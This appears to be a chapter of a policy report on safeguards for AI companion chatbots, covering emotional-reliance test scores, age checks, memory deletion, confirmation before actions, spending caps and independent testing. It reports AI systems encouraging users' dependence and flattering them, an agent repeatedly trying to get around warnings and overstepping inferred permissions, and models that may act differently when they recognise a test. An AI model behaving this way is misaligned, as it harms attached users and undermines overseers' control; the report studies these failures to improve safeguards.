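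Scores from different documents aren't comparable. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it scored the same two older models again, at 0.688 and 0.986. GPT-5.1 Instant got 0.945, slightly below the October model's 0.986, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, got 0.785. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 0.938 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.955 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Later models have mostly kept the improvement of October 2025 but haven't steadily built on it.

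Two OpenAI documents report tests of harder situations. *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) tests ChatGPT's new voice models on recordings from real users and on prompts that OpenAI generated. *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses long conversations in which a simulated user keeps pushing the model towards bad replies, and adds a stricter test for users under 18. Each row below compares an older model with its replacement.

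| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, prompts from real users | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Voice, generated prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Long simulated conversations | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Users under 18 | 0.937 | 0.921 |

Only the generated voice prompts show a clear change, as OpenAI did not find the other differences statistically significant. The gap between the two voice tests matters for companions. OpenAI says the recordings from real users often involve longer histories, more ambiguity and persistent attempts to steer the model, and an attached user's conversations are likely to have all three. Training can therefore fix the clear cases a company anticipates without fixing those that arise in real use.

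The score for long conversations is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is calculated per message. If each reply independently had a 96.1% chance of passing, a conversation with 30 replies would have a 30% chance of containing no violations (0.961³⁰). Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real chance would be higher. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult.

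A chatbot's reply can comply with policy and still strengthen a user's attachment to it. In August 2026, OpenAI's new models passed about 92% of its under-18 emotional reliance tests. Over the following weeks, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's teen mode with 168 everyday prompts and found that it still talked like a friend. When a tester mentioned friends' concerns about talking to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the worry was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted violations in difficult cases, while Common Sense Media also counted milder behavior, such as claiming to have preferences.

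Other independent tests support the same conclusion. INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark from Hugging Face researchers, gives models 368 prompts based on how people talk to companions. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models first tested reinforced companionship far more often than they set boundaries, though newer models have since replaced them. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT's safeguards weakened as conversations with supposed 13-year-olds went on.

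These tests all measure the model's replies. To learn whether the October 2025 update made anyone less dependent, OpenAI would have had to assign people to the old or new model for some weeks and compare the two groups, as Kirk and colleagues did with warm and cold models.

### Age checks

Many protections apply only to minors, so providers have to work out which users are minors. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they are active and the age they give. It moves accounts that seem to belong to minors to the teen mode. Adults moved by mistake can leave the mode by proving their age to an outside verification service.

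Common Sense Media registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, and its testers talked like young teenagers for a week. They sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to its teen protections, even when a tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT correctly repeated the age. A parent who saw that reply could easily assume the protections were on.

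Making the age estimate more sensitive would identify more children but also misclassify more adults. If an app with 100 million adult users wrongly classed 1% of them as children, a million people would have to verify their age or accept a restricted companion. Checking everyone's documents would avoid the need to estimate age, but it could link users' legal names to some of their most private records. If the provider later failed, it might sell those records along with its other assets.

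Most families get no benefit from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them, according to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, which draws on experience with social media. Quiet Hours enforces a limit by shutting ChatGPT at times a parent chooses, but a teenager can get round it by changing the time zone on their phone. Age checks don't help lonely adults.

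### Control over memory

Letting people inspect and correct a companion's records protects them from its mistakes, if they can see its conclusions as well as their own words. It is harder to check from outside whether "forget" really deletes something. A tester could store an invented fact, let the companion draw a conclusion from it, delete the fact, and then search the summaries, prompts and logs for both. Verì hasn't run such a test on the whole of Relic, and the commercial companies have published none that outsiders can repeat. Deleting a conversation also can't remove what a model has already learned from it. According to Common Sense Media, a request to OpenAI only keeps data out of future training.

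Deleting memories can conflict with protecting users in a crisis. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants companies to treat such requests as a safety matter instead of a routine edit. That is reasonable for a child. For adults, a delete button that didn't work on the most sensitive subjects would be useless where they need it most. A companion could still respond to the danger in the current conversation and delete the record afterwards.

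Export is the least tested of these controls. A useful study would test whether people who can export their history are more likely to leave a companion they no longer want, or only more likely to start again with another.

### Making it possible to leave

There is unusually good evidence for having a companion say a plain goodbye and let the user leave. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left soonest after a plain farewell, and the wellbeing app Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that does this. A program could enforce it by discarding anything the model writes after a farewell until the user returns.

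The program would have to recognise when a user is saying goodbye, and it can pressure the user to stay before then. Even after ChatGPT had almost stopped asking follow-up questions in its crisis replies, it still ended many of them with an offer to continue talking. It told a tester who described signs of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

When a company retires or replaces a model, advance notice gives users time to save their history, try the replacement and say goodbye. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o and three months' notice of a later change of default model, but nobody seems to have measured whether the longer notice made the change less painful. A long notice period might also be painful for someone who spends it trying to save the companion.

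Dependent users most need warning before a companion is withdrawn, but some safeguards don't provide it. Verì's system automatically suspends the companion, Gumi, if it detects a sign of dependency. This would suddenly take Gumi away from the person most likely to be hurt by the loss. Neither of the two people in the trial triggered the rule, so its effect is unknown. Reducing contact gradually and involving a person who could help seems safer, though that is also untested.

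### Asking before acting

Per-action confirmation requires a companion to get the user's approval before it does something consequential. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results from an earlier product that carried out tasks through a web browser. OpenAI had trained the model to ask for approval, and it did so in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate. It asked every time before completing a payment or changing who could open a file, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message.

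The 2025 agent had two further protections that are poorly suited to a companion. On sensitive websites, such as a bank's, it paused whenever the user became inactive or moved to another page. OpenAI also turned off its memory so that a malicious website couldn't trick it into revealing remembered information. Muse and dots are meant to remember and to work while the user is away, so their makers need other protections.

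Meta relies on the Sentinel to safeguard Muse. According to Constantin, the Sentinel distinguishes permission to read from permission to change things, and its permissions expire. It allows low-risk tasks and pauses for approval before consequential ones. Each user's agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine, can't see passwords or card numbers, and records every action. The design is careful, but no published figures show how often the Sentinel allows risky actions, like the message that gave a buyer Matt Robb's home address.

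OpenAI has published far more about dots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind them, describes a confirmation policy written for agents that act unprompted. A second model, called auto-review, checks certain commands before they run. It blocks any command it classes as unsafe and sends the dot an instruction not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested auto-review on records from its employees' dots, which it had edited so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the message that had authorised it. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

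Other results in the same document support blocking over warning. The model never completed an action that auto-review had blocked, but in 15% to 17% of runs it kept trying to get around a warning that only prohibited an action. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap isn't an exact measure, but we would expect such a gap if enforced limits hold better than instructed ones.

OpenAI also changed what dots were allowed to do halfway through a task. They responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change in permission was explicit. They did worse on a series of tasks in which they had to infer the limits, overstepping in 8.6% of cases when there were five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none had severe consequences.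 In an office, that might put a detail in the wrong document, but a companion could mention the row with Tom while booking a table. A companion would also handle far more than twelve tasks in a year.

The appendix on dots covers malicious emails, permissions, deception and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour, but reports no test of emotional reliance. Elsewhere, the system card reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance with users under 18, and says that the model should not encourage exclusive relationships with anyone. But that test covers the model's replies in conversation, whereas a dot can also text its user first and remember what she said last month. Constantin's report on Muse mentions no such test either, although a news article could easily leave one out. Both companies present these products as helpers, which may be why their published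 safety work is mainly about the products taking wrong actions and not about users' attachment to them.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

Some limits, such as a spending cap, work without the user reading anything. The program adds up what the companion has spent and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit. A cap of $50 a week limits a user's losses to $2,600 a year, however persuasive the companion is, unless it persuades her to raise the cap. The cap also doesn't stop her from making unwise purchases within it. A delay of a day or two before an increase takes effect would help with the first problem.

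In read-only mode, a companion can look at files or messages but not change or send them. Feng and colleagues want this mode built into the frameworks that people adapt, so that users don't have to wait for an accident before imposing it. It prevents direct damage, but the companion can still read everything and suggest what the user should write. Paul, for example, could still decline the quiz himself at the companion's suggestion.

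Feng and colleagues also recommend that a companion send nothing unless the model actively decides to, the opposite of dylan-heartbeat's default. In Verì's design, too, sending no reply is a valid outcome when a timer wakes Gumi. Defaulting to silence prevents accidental messages, but not unwelcome ones that the model decides to send.

The same researchers want refusals stored as rules that the program enforces, rather than as notes that the model might not follow. If a user says she doesn't want messages about her ex-husband, software has to turn that sentence into a rule, and it can misread her. Buttons for "never", "not this week" and "ask me later" would remove much of the guesswork. A refusal about a subject would be harder to enforce than one about a time of day, because a model would have to judge what each message was about.

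None of these limits has been tested on attached users. Their advantage is that testers can check whether they work by trying to break them, without knowing what the user feels.

### Protective visibility

Some users choose not to oversee everything their companion does, out of respect for it. The woman with the email tool wanted her companion's letters to stay private, and another woman rarely interfered with what her companion wrote in its diaries. Feng and colleagues therefore propose "protective visibility". Users need not review what a companion writes about itself, but two kinds of activity should stay open to inspection and correction, however the user thinks of the relationship.

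The principle covers two things. The first is any record about the user, including the system's conclusions, later revisions and what is actually deleted when the user asks the system to forget something. The second is any act with consequences beyond the relationship, such as a public post, a purchase or a message to someone else. The forum post that disclosed one woman's occupation is an example of the second.

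The principle protects privacy within the relationship without hiding what affects the user or other people, but its boundary could be hard to draw. A companion's diary might say "she sounded lonely today, so I waited for her", which is about both the user and the companion. If the program feeds that entry back to the model, it functions as a record about the user and should be treated as one. Visibility also protects only people who look, and the pen pals who received the companion's letters couldn't tell whether anyone had checked the letters.

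Feng and colleagues also propose that systems show users which limits the program enforces, which depend on the model following an instruction, and which are only defaults. Users could then judge how far to trust a promise such as "I won't message you at work". Nobody has yet tested whether people understand such labels or change their settings because of them.

### Will an attached user simply approve?

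People stop reading questions they see too often. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts, often because the alerts weren't relevant to the patient. OpenAI's 91% measures how often its agent asked for approval, but not how often users read the question before giving it.

A companion can protect its user better by asking for her approval less often. Suppose it asks 20 times a week, and she would refuse five of the year's 1,040 requests if she read them properly. If she reads one in ten, she will catch 0.5 of the five on average. Now suppose the program approves routine requests itself and asks her only twice a week, and she reads half of those requests. She will then catch 2.5 on average, or 2 if the program has wrongly approved one of the five. This invented example shows why Meta and OpenAI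 use a second system to decide which requests are worth asking about.

Even without fatigue, Paul could read every message carefully and still approve it, because he has come to agree with the companion that he needs a quiet night. Confirmation checks that an action matches what he wants at that moment, and the companion has helped to shape what he wants. Warnings may not help much either, since they made little difference in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

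No experiment has shown that attached users approve more, and the interviews with women who built their own companions give evidence for and against this. It would be sensible to design for the possibility that attachment matters. The program could write the confirmation screen in plain words, outside the persona's voice, and state who first suggested the action. It could also show the pattern: "You have declined seven invitations since October. Your companion suggested six of these." Paul might still approve the eighth refusal, but he would know how often the companion had suggested the earlier ones. Requests for wider permissions could also come from the program, so that refusing one didn't feel like hurting a friend.

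### Changing what the company wants

Any of the safeguards described so far can fail if the company rewards the opposite behaviour. One remedy is to judge new versions by their effect on users instead of by engagement. A company could ask a random sample of users about loneliness, sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down, and reject any version that made these worse. It would have to look at the worst-affected users as well as the average, since harm seems to be concentrated in a few people. Surveys also miss people who don't answer, and a model trained directly on users' reports of feeling better might learn to flatter users into giving those reports.

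Companies already find it hard to stop a release because of a bad safety result. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.1% of the time, against 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in tests with real users. Those tests were better evidence than the popularity ratings behind the sycophantic update of 2025, but OpenAI still had to explain, after the model was in use, why the two kinds of test gave different results.

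During a test conversation in the teen mode about four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the tester preferred. Companies train models on such choices. Common Sense Media wants such requests kept out of crisis conversations, which would also avoid teaching a model to please people who are in danger.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging; we return to such a person because they improve our lives. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude can give emotional support while helping someone find other support. This is close to the distinction between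 attachment and dependence. But the constitution sets an aim for the model and doesn't stop a company from choosing between versions based on how well they retain users. Goutbeek cites Anthropic's abandonment of an earlier safety pledge and OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure as signs that voluntary commitments weaken under financial pressure.

Goutbeek, an analyst at the European Policy Centre, proposes that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act restrict advertising on AI products used for emotional or therapeutic purposes. The proposal responds to OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would bring advertising to ChatGPT's free version. A restriction would weaken the incentive to prolong conversations and collect intimate details. It would be easy to apply to Replika but hard to apply to ChatGPT, where a user may discuss a spreadsheet and then a divorce in the same chat. To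 withhold adverts from the discussion of the divorce, OpenAI would have to analyse the chat more closely so that it could classify it as emotional. The restriction also would not cover the commission a companion earns on purchases or the subscriptions that people are afraid to cancel.

Goutbeek's other main proposal is independent testing modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Buyers can't judge a car's safety in a showroom, and the ratings give manufacturers a reason to do better than the law requires. A programme for companions could test every product with the same simulated users, including one who says goodbye, one who mentions suicide and one who asks for help declining an invitation. It could also simulate a lonely user over several months and publish how each companion behaved. For products with tools, it could check whether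 spending caps and refusals hold.

Common Sense Media's ratings are an early version of this and have already had a small effect. After seeing a draft, OpenAI updated a help page to say that alerts take about three hours to start working.

A companion is harder to test than a car. The company can change it the week after its test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. A simulated user is also a much poorer substitute for someone who has confided in a companion for two years than a crash-test dummy is for a human body. In Europe, Goutbeek adds, studying these chatbots in a clinical setting would class them as medical devices, which would discourage the research that regulators need. Testers could account for changes to the companion by retesting after major updates without telling the company when. To test with a real two-year history, they would need volunteers willing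 to share their records and a provider willing to let them.
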